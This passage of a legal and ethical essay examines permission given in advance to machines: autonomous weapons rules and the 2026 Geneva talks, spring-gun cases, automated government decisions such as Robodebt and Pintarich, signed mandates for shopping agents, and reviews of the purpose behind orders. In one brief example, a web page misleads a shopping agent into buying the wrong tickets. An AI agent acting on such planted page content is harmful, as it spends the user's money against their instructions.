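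A weapon can pass all three and still be unlawful to use in most places. Suppose lawyers review a system that fires at any small craft within 500 metres. Off a deserted coast during a war, where only enemy boats operate, it might hit only lawful targets, so it is not inherently indiscriminate. In the harbour it would kill fishermen, so the captain could be wrong to switch it on there even if the lawyers were right to approve it. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on the military advantage and the civilians present that day, which a lawyer reviewing a prototype years earlier doesn't know.

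A review under Article 36 can give a more useful answer than yes or no. It covers whether a weapon would be unlawful in "some" circumstances as well as all, so reviewers can identify the places and uses in which it would be unlawful, and commanders can turn those findings into limits. A captain can check an attack against an approval "for use at sea, outside shipping lanes, against vessels over 50 metres long", but may mistake a finding that the weapon is simply "lawful" for approval of the attack itself.

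The directive allows "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, which raises the same issue because the law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* defends the standard, arguing that the law already excuses honest and reasonable accidents and that the directive goes further by setting a limit on them. That is a fair defence of the rule for approving weapons, but it does not excuse a commander who could have avoided a particular accident by waiting ten minutes, even if the weapon's overall record was acceptable.

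### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Their latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. The legal news site Jurist reports that the conference instead gave the group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

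Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Supporters mainly argued that the existing laws of war were written without automated targeting in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which also wants binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control", said it regretted the outcome.

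The United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia objected to the procedure and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Russia has also said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says both countries want a freer hand to develop such weapons. One reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, is that the United States might need them if its competitors build them. Because the convention works by consensus, either country could have blocked the mandate alone.

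Russia is right that the existing law applies. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded market must still distinguish fighters from civilians, even though no treaty mentions drones. But the duties of distinction and proportionality do not limit how long a permission may last or require that someone be able to withdraw it. A treaty could impose both requirements, while a voluntary text could only recommend them.

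Supporters could also negotiate outside this convention, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines after the consensus rule had prevented a full ban within it. That treaty has changed what many armies do, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way.

The experts already have earlier texts to build on. Their 2019 principle that people remain accountable also refers to a responsible chain of human command and control. In 2023 six states, including the United States and Britain, built on this in draft articles under which human operators and commanders would apply the law of armed conflict through that chain. The group's own report that year added that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A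 working text of May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term, "judgement", with "control", the term its critics prefer. These provisions resemble the limits that Boulanin and colleagues recommend, but "when necessary" and "context-appropriate" leave most of the decision to the state using the weapon.

### The rules against the three questions

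| Rule | Standing: who may give permission? | Timing: when, and for how long? | Purpose: is the aim legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Names who approves the weapon, but sets no rank for authorising its use | Engagements must stay within the time and area the commander intends; approvals do not expire | Requires users to follow the law of war and rules of engagement; no check on the aim of the mission |
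| Waiver | Deputy secretary of defense | No fixed limit, though Congress must learn the expected duration | Requires "urgent military need", which is a reason for haste and not a test of the aim |
| Senate committee's text | Would put the existing review into law | Would require a way to stop the weapon | Would keep records of why the weapon chose a target, but not of why the mission took place |
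| Autonomous Warfare Command memo | Provides for a commander, with nothing reported on who may authorise use | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| Article 36 review | Leaves the choice of reviewers to each state | Takes place before use, and cannot judge a particular attack | Unanswered |
| Geneva experts' texts | A responsible human chain of command | Limits on duration, area and scale "when necessary" | Unanswered |

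The rules are clearest about who must approve a weapon and vaguest about who must approve its use. The rules on timing are improving, but they mostly leave commanders to choose the limits. The rules do little to restrict the purpose for which a weapon is used. The captain off the invaded island would have little trouble meeting them, even though the captain's own government started the war, because the battery is exempt from senior review, a sailor is supervising it, its targets are missiles, and the order to defend the ship came through a proper chain of command.

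## What does civil law let a device or computer do on permission given earlier?

The rules on autonomous weapons mostly concern who approves a weapon and the limits within which it works. Civil courts have long used a simpler test for devices, which compares what the device did with what its owner could lawfully have done in person. The test comes from cases about spring guns, which are firearms rigged to a wire or a door so that an intruder sets them off.

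### Tulips and fruit jars

In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the English Court of Common Pleas held a man liable for an injury caused by a spring gun in his walled garden. He had set the gun, with wires across the paths, after thieves took flowers and roots worth £20, and he had put up no warning. The gun wounded a man who had climbed in to catch a stray peafowl. Justice Burrough said that the owner would have had no right even to detain this trespasser had he been there, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

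Chief Justice Best cared more about the missing warning, which he took as evidence of the owner's purpose, as Bohlen and Burns (1926) explain in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*. An owner who hides a spring gun probably wants to hurt somebody, since one who wanted to keep people out would tell them about it. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), Best and his colleagues had rejected the claim of a trespasser who knew that a wood contained spring guns. That decision caused such protest that in 1827 Parliament made it an offence to set a spring gun with intent to kill or gravely injure, except inside a dwelling at night.

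The best-known American case, *Katko v. Briney* (1971), concerns an empty farmhouse in Iowa that thieves had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 its owners, Edward and Bertha Briney, tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot destroyed part of his shin bone. Katko pleaded guilty to theft and paid a $50 fine. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award.

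The court quoted section 85 of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. In the second edition, of 1965, section 85 protects someone who sets a deadly device only if the intrusion was in fact one they could have met with deadly force had they been present. If the Brineys had been in the bedroom, they could not lawfully have shot a man for taking jars, so they could not leave a shotgun there to do it. A warning sign would not have helped them either. Under the passage the court quoted, an owner cannot gain a right to inflict such harm by announcing it, which conflicts with most of the reasoning in *Ilott*.

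### When a child or a firefighter opens the door

The words "in fact" make this test strict. A householder who shoots a harmless visitor, honestly and reasonably taking him for a dangerous burglar, may escape liability. In *State v. Green* (1921), a South Carolina court refused to extend that excuse to a man who had left a spring gun in an unoccupied house. Bohlen and Burns defend the distinction because a person at the scene, however suspicious things look, might still realise the truth and hold fire, which a spring gun cannot do. The owner therefore bears the risk that the device will injure someone harmless.

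Two cases from the 1920s show who those people were. In Virginia, a spring gun killed a policeman who was checking a shop door, and the court upheld the shopkeeper's conviction for second-degree murder. In Missouri, a spring gun killed a 17-year-old who was breaking into a soft-drink stand that held less than six dollars' worth of property, and the owner was guilty of manslaughter.

Suppose lightning sets an empty house alight and a trap gun shoots a firefighter who forces the bedroom door. The owner would have had no right to shoot the firefighter if present, and so is liable, however likely it was that the next person through the door would be an armed robber. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), where a pistol rigged in a garage had shot a 16-year-old in the face, California's Supreme Court called such devices "without mercy or discretion" and named children, firefighters and police officers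 among the people they endanger.

The California court also refused to apply the as-if-present test in criminal cases, because guilt would then depend on who happened to open the door. Courts can use the test afterwards to decide whether the owner must pay, but it is seriously weak as a guide to conduct because an owner loading the gun can't know who will come. Iowa's legislature later dealt with that problem by punishing the act of setting the gun. Under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), anyone who sets a spring gun or trap that can seriously injure a person commits an offence, whoever the victim turns out to be.

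Bohlen and Burns also doubted that the principle covers every device. Courts allow barbed wire, even though it scratches harmless trespassers whom the landowner, if present, would first have to ask to leave. The harm is slight, people expect such fences, and nobody can patrol a long boundary all day. They thought a second exception could be made for a gun set to protect an occupied home at an hour when hardly anyone but a burglar would enter. An innocent victim would then resemble a bystander hit by a careful shot in self-defence. They admitted that no court had accepted this.

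The harbour captain would fail the as-if-present test, because a captain looking at the fisherman would not have been justified in firing. The order given in empty sea passes the test whenever the battery fires at a real missile. If the battery shot down a stray private jet, however, the law of war might excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, whereas the rule in *State v. Green* would not. Civil law can be stricter because an owner rarely needs a spring gun, whereas a ship under attack needs its defences. But the reason for the strict rule is that nobody was there who might have noticed the mistake, and that applies equally to the battery.

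Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, considers what *Katko* implies for security robots. A robot with a camera might recognise a child or a uniform, which would answer part of the objection to spring guns, but its owner would still have no right to maim a man to protect fruit jars.

### Laws that put a computer in an official's place

Unlike a householder acting in self-defence, officials have only the powers that legislation gives them. In *iDecide*, Justice Melissa Perry (2019) of Australia's Federal Court argues that automation therefore needs its own legal authority. A statute that gives a power to a senior official often allows other authorised staff to use it, but Perry says nobody should assume that it also covers software. If it did, she says, a court would have to determine whether the decision belonged to the programmer, the official who wrote the policy, the official in charge, or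 the computer itself.

Legislatures have dealt with this by specifying whose decision it is. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 provides that a decision on benefits may be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions and exercise powers, and then treats the minister as having made those decisions. Perry calls such provisions highly artificial, and they are, since no minister has thought about the individual visa. They are still useful, because the applicant knows whose decision to challenge and the government can't reply that no one with authority made it.

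Laws that authorise automated decisions can give those decisions legal force without ensuring that they are well judged. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal laws, requires express authority before a system makes a decision under legislation, and says the law should identify, by title, the person with ultimate responsibility. It tells departments to seek legal advice before automating any decision that involves discretion, such as whether somebody is a fit and proper person to hold a licence. Senate committees look for the danger that the House of Lords addressed in *British Oxygen*, that a fixed rule will be applied without considering the individual case.

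Governments do not always use all the power these laws give them. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) reports that Britain's benefits department maintains that it automates processing steps, not decisions. The report also found that automation was often leading to significant errors. Australia's immigration department told The Koala News that computers help to grant student visas but that a human officer always makes the decision to refuse one. Letting a computer approve applications by itself but not refuse them is sensible where the main danger is a wrongful refusal.

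### The tax letter in *Pintarich*

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer who had not decided that request typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. The letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43 if he paid by 30 January 2015, and that this figure included interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office then told him the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

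In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. All three judges agreed that the tax office's letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision to waive interest requires both a conclusion that somebody has reached by thinking and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed. The officer wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

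Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that requirement was becoming outdated. "Machines make contracts with machines," he wrote, and the law has to recognise decisions that no human mind has worked through. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets back a wrong version and signs it unread. He thought such a letter would still bind, and that an agency should not be able to disown what it has sent by pointing to its officer's private thoughts. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

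The majority expected such cases to be rare. Perry points out that the court had no expert evidence on this and that agencies use template systems because they work on a very large scale. It is also hard to see why the citizen should carry the risk. The tax office chose the software and the wording of its templates, and it could have had someone read a letter with more than A$300,000 at stake. The tax office's best argument is that Parliament allowed a waiver only where an official was satisfied of certain things, and nobody had considered them. Kerr's approach leaves room for that argument, because an agency may be able to show that a decision was legally invalid, though this is harder than claiming that no decision was made.

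A private company made a similar excuse before a Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him the difference in fare.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The system compared those figures with what people had reported to the benefits agency. If the totals differed and the person did not explain the difference or supply payslips, some of them years old, the system spread the income evenly over the period and calculated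 a debt from the average.

Suppose a student receives benefits for the first half of a year, earning nothing, and then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. The year's income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Averaging makes it look as if the student earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and hid it, although the student reported every fortnight correctly and owes nothing.

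The law did allow computers to make decisions about benefits. As the Attorney-General's Department notes in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), social security legislation had contained a provision like the one in the Migration Act since 2001. But the law did not allow treating an average as proof of a debt. As with the shotgun in the farmhouse, a person would have had no more right to do this than the machine. The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that an average was not proof of a debt, in a case Deanna Amato had brought over her own debt.

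When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Santow and Sacher (2026) put the number of people affected at half a million and the final cost to taxpayers at about A$2 billion. They also say the scheme contributed to self-harm in some cases.

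A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Departmental lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, yet the proposal ministers considered the next year said no change in the law was needed. Checking the software later would not have fixed this, because the program was doing roughly what its designers wanted. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also wanted a body to audit such systems.

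By late 2026 Australia still had no such framework. The Attorney-General's Department had counted 46 pieces of legislation that authorise automated decisions, with differing safeguards, and it consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government again said it would develop a framework, as Pollock (2026) reports in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, it would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. OPAX's online record of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no progress after that day.

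Automation has meanwhile spread. In November 2025 the government made it compulsory to use a tool that classifies older people for care funding from data that human assessors collect. *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (iTnews) reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating complaints about the tool. In June 2026 Santow and Sacher objected that a bill on disability support would enable automated decisions with few safeguards. Parliament passed the bill in August, amid what *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) describes as denials about automation.

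### The European right to a human decision

The European Union starts from the person affected. Under Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people have the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan is the usual example. The rule has three exceptions:

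- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

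An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. A German agency calculated credit scores, and lenders used them in deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning would fit a case where an officer approves targets in 20 seconds each, but the regulation does not apply to military operations.

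The exceptions for contract and consent let the person affected take part in giving permission, which neither the fisherman nor the welfare recipient did. But consent may offer little protection. Someone who needs a loan this week will tick the box, and will probably know less about the scoring system than a patient knows about the treatments in a living will. The right to contest the outcome afterwards protects people more, because they then know what the machine decided and can raise facts it missed, but it only helps if someone can reverse the decision.

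Britain kept the European rule when it left the EU, but has since loosened it. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions as long as safeguards exist, and keeps tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening the rule, by letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision.

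### Software agents with a signed mandate

People now give permission in advance to software that shops, books and pays for them. This is less of a problem in contract law than the tax letter was for the majority in *Pintarich*. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form contracts with each other even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did.

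Courts may still need to know what somebody was thinking, and they can look to the programmer. In 2017 the trading firm B2C2 used software that quoted a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, if market data ran short. A fault on the exchange Quoine triggered it, and the software sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the exchange had no right to, because the programmer had not set the price to exploit a mistake by others. One judge dissented, thinking that any honest trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something was wrong. The same disagreement arises over bound discretion, where lives are at stake.

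A signed mandate is meant to set out the permission clearly enough to avoid such disputes. Google published one design, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. Users who are present at the purchase approve and sign the actual basket of goods, while those who will be away sign an "intent mandate" beforehand. The intent mandate records what the user wants in ordinary words and has an expiry time. It can also restrict the sellers or products and require that the purchase be refundable. Google's announcement calls the price limits, timing and other conditions "rules of engagement". The cryptographic signature lets a seller or bank check that the user's key signed the mandate and that nobody has altered it since.

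Suppose a user authorises an agent to buy two tickets for a Saturday concert, for no more than $200, by noon on Friday. The agent might go wrong in several ways:

- It pays $240. A seller or payment company that received the mandate could have seen the limit and refused, so there is a good case for making it bear the loss.
- It pays $180 on Friday evening. The price is acceptable but the permission has lapsed, and again anyone who checked would have known.
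- It pays $190 for two seats behind a pillar. The purchase fits every term, and the user will probably have to accept it unless the seller misdescribed the seats.
- It buys two tickets for Sunday because a web page misled it. The user can show that this was not the order, but may still have to argue with the seller, the agent's developer and the card company about who pays.

Under ordinary agency law, a person who appoints a human agent is bound by deals within the authority they gave, and by deals the other side reasonably believed were within it. A visible limit makes that belief unreasonable. A human agent who exceeds their authority can be made to compensate the other side, but software has no money and no legal personality, so the user, the seller, the developer or a payment company has to bear the loss. American law caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50,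 but the cap does not cover a charge made by someone with actual or apparent authority. Lawmakers wrote that rule with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies when a user authorises a software agent that then buys the wrong thing.

The mandate is a better record than most of the military permissions because it has an expiry time and the other party can check its terms before acting. It also covers a decision with lower stakes, since the user is mostly risking their own money and a bank can return $240.

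## How can the purpose behind an order be checked before a machine acts on it?

A shopping agent's signed mandate does not include the user's reason for wanting the tickets, and the bank does not need it. The reason matters for an order to use force, because an official may be permitted to order an attack for one purpose, while ordering the same attack for another purpose can be an abuse of power.

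### What Aquinas required

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas set three conditions for a just war (New Advent, *Question 40. War*). A sovereign must order the war, the people attacked must deserve it through some fault, and those who fight must have a right intention, meaning that they aim to advance good or avoid evil. A war that meets the first two conditions can still be "rendered unlawful through a wicked intention". Aquinas's examples, taken from Augustine, include cruelty, a thirst for vengeance and the lust for power.

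A ruler's aim is harder to verify than his identity. He can prove his identity with a seal, or today with a code, that someone else checks against a record, but nobody keeps a record of his real aim. He may misstate it, have several aims at once, or change his mind. War also gives him honest reasons for secrecy. Aquinas allowed commanders to hide their plans from the enemy as long as they did not lie or break promises, and a government can't easily explain its plans to its own citizens without the enemy hearing too.

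When a state gives the order, it is unclear whose aim counts. Katie Grimes argues in *Elusive Intentions* (2019) that scholars have tended to assume that a nation intends whatever its head of state says it intends. She objects that a stated intention may be insincere, that a nation's intentions are collective, and that intentions have much more to do with action than scholars have realised. This is plausible, but it helps historians more than someone reviewing an order, because the most telling conduct, such as whether an army goes home once it has driven out an invader, comes after the machines have acted. Before then, the reviewer can judge only by the preparations.

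### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply right intention to the weapon itself. Their first objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a computer. Their second is that software could not act for reasons, even if it learned to judge as well as people do. They argue that to act for a reason, an agent needs some attitude towards it, such as a belief that it counts in favour of the act, and that software has no such attitudes. Software might kill an enemy who is about to attack civilians, but not *because* he is about to attack them.

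Purves and colleagues compare the machine to two human soldiers. One is a sociopath who is unmoved by killing, and the other is a racist who kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if he never broke a rule. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection to the machine could be outweighed if machines behaved significantly better than soldiers. They also accept that, oddly, the objection applies to a landmine that can choose its victims but not to an ordinary one, even though the first might spare civilians.

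Wood (2018), in *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, replies that judging an act by its motive confuses a good agent with a good act. A racist soldier who does exactly what a decent soldier would have done is a worse person, but his act is no worse. Wood thinks reasons matter in war only because they affect how people behave.

Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* describes Steven Green, whom the US Army enlisted under a waiver for his criminal record. In Iraq, Green told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and on a screening form he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". He and other soldiers later raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and younger sister. Green's motive mattered because it was a warning of what he would do. The case also gives reason to doubt that checking purposes beforehand will prevent such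 crimes, because Green's superiors left him on duty even though he had put his purpose in writing.

A machine cannot hate anyone, and *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that this makes it morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons but might not.

Other philosophers look for the reasons in the people who send the machine. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that if a weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility for what it does, and making it fight our wars might wrong it. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who built and deployed it, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm would follow. Schieman adds that even human soldiers fight for the ends of their political community and not only for their own. Robert Sparrow, a leading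 critic of these weapons, argues that they disrespect the enemy's humanity. He acknowledges in *Robots and respect* that the strongest form of this argument depends on seeing the robot as the killer. If people kill *by means of* the robot, the argument has to rely on conventions about what respect requires.

The reply works well for a weapon with a narrow task, such as a ship's missile defence. The captain switches it on to protect the crew, and it would be strange to look for that reason inside the weapon. The reply works badly for the peacetime system that Phillips imagines, because nobody had any reason for the particular war it starts. Purves and Jenkins have since raised a different objection with Skerker, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, so a commander cannot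 pass the privilege of targeting them to a robot. This objection concerns who has the standing to attack, so it would apply even if the commander's reasons were excellent.

### Four checks on one order

If the sender's reasons are the ones that count, someone has to examine the sender. Suppose a government is fighting an armed group on its own territory, under a parliamentary resolution that covers attacks on the group. The defence minister orders a drone to destroy a rocket depot at dawn on Friday. The order carries the minister's genuine code, its stated aim is to protect nearby towns from rockets, and the depot does contain rockets. But the minister chose this depot and this day because the explosion will close the only road to a town that supports the opposition, two days before an election.

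| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result for the depot order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The order came from the minister and nobody has altered it | Whether the minister may give it, or why the minister gave it | Passes |
| Legal basis | The law lets this official order this kind of attack | Whether the official is using the power for the reason the law grants it | Passes |
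| Stated aim | The declared aim is a permissible one and the attack would serve it | Whether the declared aim is the real one | Passes |
| Likely effect | What else the attack will probably do | Whether the official wants those effects | Raises doubts |

A reviewer applying the check on effects will catch this order only by looking beyond the battlefield. One who counts only the rockets destroyed and the civilians hurt will probably approve it. The drone's software could verify the code and recognise a depot, but it would have no information about the election unless someone had supplied it.

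Even a reviewer who notices the road has reason to question the minister's purpose but no proof that it is improper, because an honest minister might give the same order if the group planned to move the rockets on Saturday. One way courts deal with mixed motives when they review officials' decisions is to ask whether the official would have decided the same thing without the improper aim. A reviewer could test the minister's order this way by proposing an alternative, such as striking on Monday or using a smaller bomb that spares the road. If the alternative would destroy the rockets just as surely and the minister still refuses it, the stated aim no longer explains the order.

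### Judges and legislatures

To get a search warrant, American police must show a judge probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Their motives matter much less. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop is lawful if the police have probable cause to believe the driver broke a traffic law, even if they stopped the car for some other reason. By that standard, the rockets would justify the strike on the depot, whatever the minister wanted.

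The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists in the United States, comes closer to testing purpose. A senior official must certify that gathering foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the surveillance. If the target is American, the judge must also find that the certification is not clearly erroneous. This still checks only the stated aim. Under the same rule, the minister could truthfully certify that destroying rockets was a significant purpose of the attack.

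Legislators voting on a war can examine its purpose more openly, because they can question the government in public. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion supporting military action in Syria, and the government dropped the plan. But legislators often depend on the government for their facts. In August 1964 the Johnson administration reported two attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, the second of which almost certainly never took place. Congress then authorised force in Vietnam, by 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate.

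A vote also approves a war or a policy before anyone gives particular orders. In the example, parliament approved the fight against the armed group before the minister chose a depot, so its approval is no evidence of why the minister chose that one.

### Military lawyers and a second signature

Military lawyers review particular attacks. Article 82 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser would ask whether the depot is a military target and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and might well clear the strike on both points. But the adviser would not normally learn from the file why the minister chose this depot over another.

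The adviser also belongs to the organisation that wants to carry out the attack. In February 2025 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force. Lawyers who know a minister can dismiss them may still give honest advice, but outsiders have less reason to rely on their approval.

Requiring two people to approve an order is a good defence against one person acting alone. American missile crews work in pairs so that a single officer cannot launch out of malice or madness. But both officers verify the same order, and neither learns why the president gave it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for this work, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

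Vasili Arkhipov, on the submarine B-59, had much more information because he had heard the explosions himself, and he also had the right to refuse. A second signature checks an order's purpose only when the second signer has similar independent knowledge and freedom to refuse. A general who approves the depot strike after reading the minister's own summary adds little, but one who comes from the region and knows about the election might add a lot, if they can refuse without losing their job.

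### How often do reviewers refuse?

Research suggests that judges approve search warrants almost automatically. de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, found that American judges eventually approved 98 per cent of the warrants they reviewed, and more than 93 per cent on first submission. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within a minute. After allowing for length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges approve many warrants without reading them carefully or in full.

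The approval rate alone would not support that conclusion. If the police expect judges to reject weak applications, they may submit only strong ones, and a careful judge would approve nearly all of them. The reading times are better evidence, because nobody can weigh a long application in a minute.

Surveillance figures from 2025 show how much a refusal rate depends on what people count. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved all 250 final applications that sought electronic surveillance. But the government must normally submit a proposed version at least seven days earlier, and it may change or withdraw the application after hearing the court's concerns. The courts' administrative office counts those proposed versions, including some applications for physical searches:

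| Outcome | Proposed applications |
|---|---|
| Granted | 157 |
| Modified | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 |
| Denied in full | 3 |
| Total | 257 |

The court refused no final applications for electronic surveillance, but it denied about 1 per cent of the proposed applications in full and changed or denied part of another 38 per cent. A critic could accurately cite the lack of refusals, and a defender could cite the changes and denials. Neither figure shows whether the court caught the bad applications, because outsiders don't know how many of the 257 were bad.

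The British vote on Syria raises a similar problem, since a government that expects to lose a vote can decide not to hold one. There seem to be no comparable published statistics for military lawyers. An armed force could learn more by mixing orders with known flaws into its exercises, including some whose plausible stated aim hides an improper one, and counting how many its reviewers stop.

### An illustration: 100,000 orders

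Low refusal rates are especially hard to interpret when bad orders are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a military issues 100,000 orders to its machines and 100 of them are illegitimate. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of the orders, while someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100 per cent.

Now suppose an automatic check catches 95 per cent of the illegitimate orders and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the legitimate ones.

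| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 flags, 95 are right, or about 4.5 per cent. Most are wrong because only one order in every 1,000 is illegitimate, and the Patriot batteries and the nuclear false alarms had the same cause. For half the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag only about one legitimate order in 1,050.

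Such a check is very useful when people have time to review the orders it flags. Reviewing all 100,000 orders for ten minutes each would take nearly 16,700 hours, while reviewing only the flagged ones would take about 350. The reviewers would never see the five illegitimate orders that the software missed, and they would make mistakes of their own. If they upheld 90 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, they would stop about 285 orders, of which about 30 per cent would be illegitimate. About 14 or 15 illegitimate orders would go ahead, rather than five, because the reviewers would wrongly clear nine or ten that the software had caught.

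When there are only seconds to act, nobody has time to review a flag, so someone has to decide beforehand how the machine should respond to one. If every flag stops the machine, it holds back 21 legitimate orders for each illegitimate one. On a warship under attack, one of those legitimate orders could be to shoot down a missile, which then sinks the ship because the order was held back. If the crew can override the flags, they will soon learn that about 21 in 22 are false and may start to dismiss them all.

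The right default depends on how much harm a delay would do. A flagged strike on the depot can usually wait for a person to review it, so the drone should hold. A missile defence can't wait, but its purpose is rarely in doubt at the moment of firing. Before the ship sails, somebody has days to work out whether it will be defending its own coast or helping to seize an island. The facts about a particular target, by contrast, may not exist until the last minute.

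The result also depends on how often the government gives illegitimate orders. If 10,000 of the 100,000 orders were illegitimate, the same check would raise 11,300 flags, and 84 per cent of them would be correct. Flags would therefore be most reliable under a government that often abuses its power. But such a government would probably also choose who sets up the check and who reads the flags.

### When people disagree about what is legitimate

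The calculation assumes that somebody knows which 100 orders are illegitimate, but people disagree about that, and the law and morality sometimes give different answers. On the morning of 11 November 1918, an American division attacked the French town of Stenay, although its commander knew that the armistice would begin at 11 o'clock. He wanted his exhausted troops to have the town's baths, and they suffered more than 300 casualties in the attack. German soldiers were still lawful targets, so a legal adviser would have had little reason to object, but a reviewer who asked what the attack would achieve might have stopped it.

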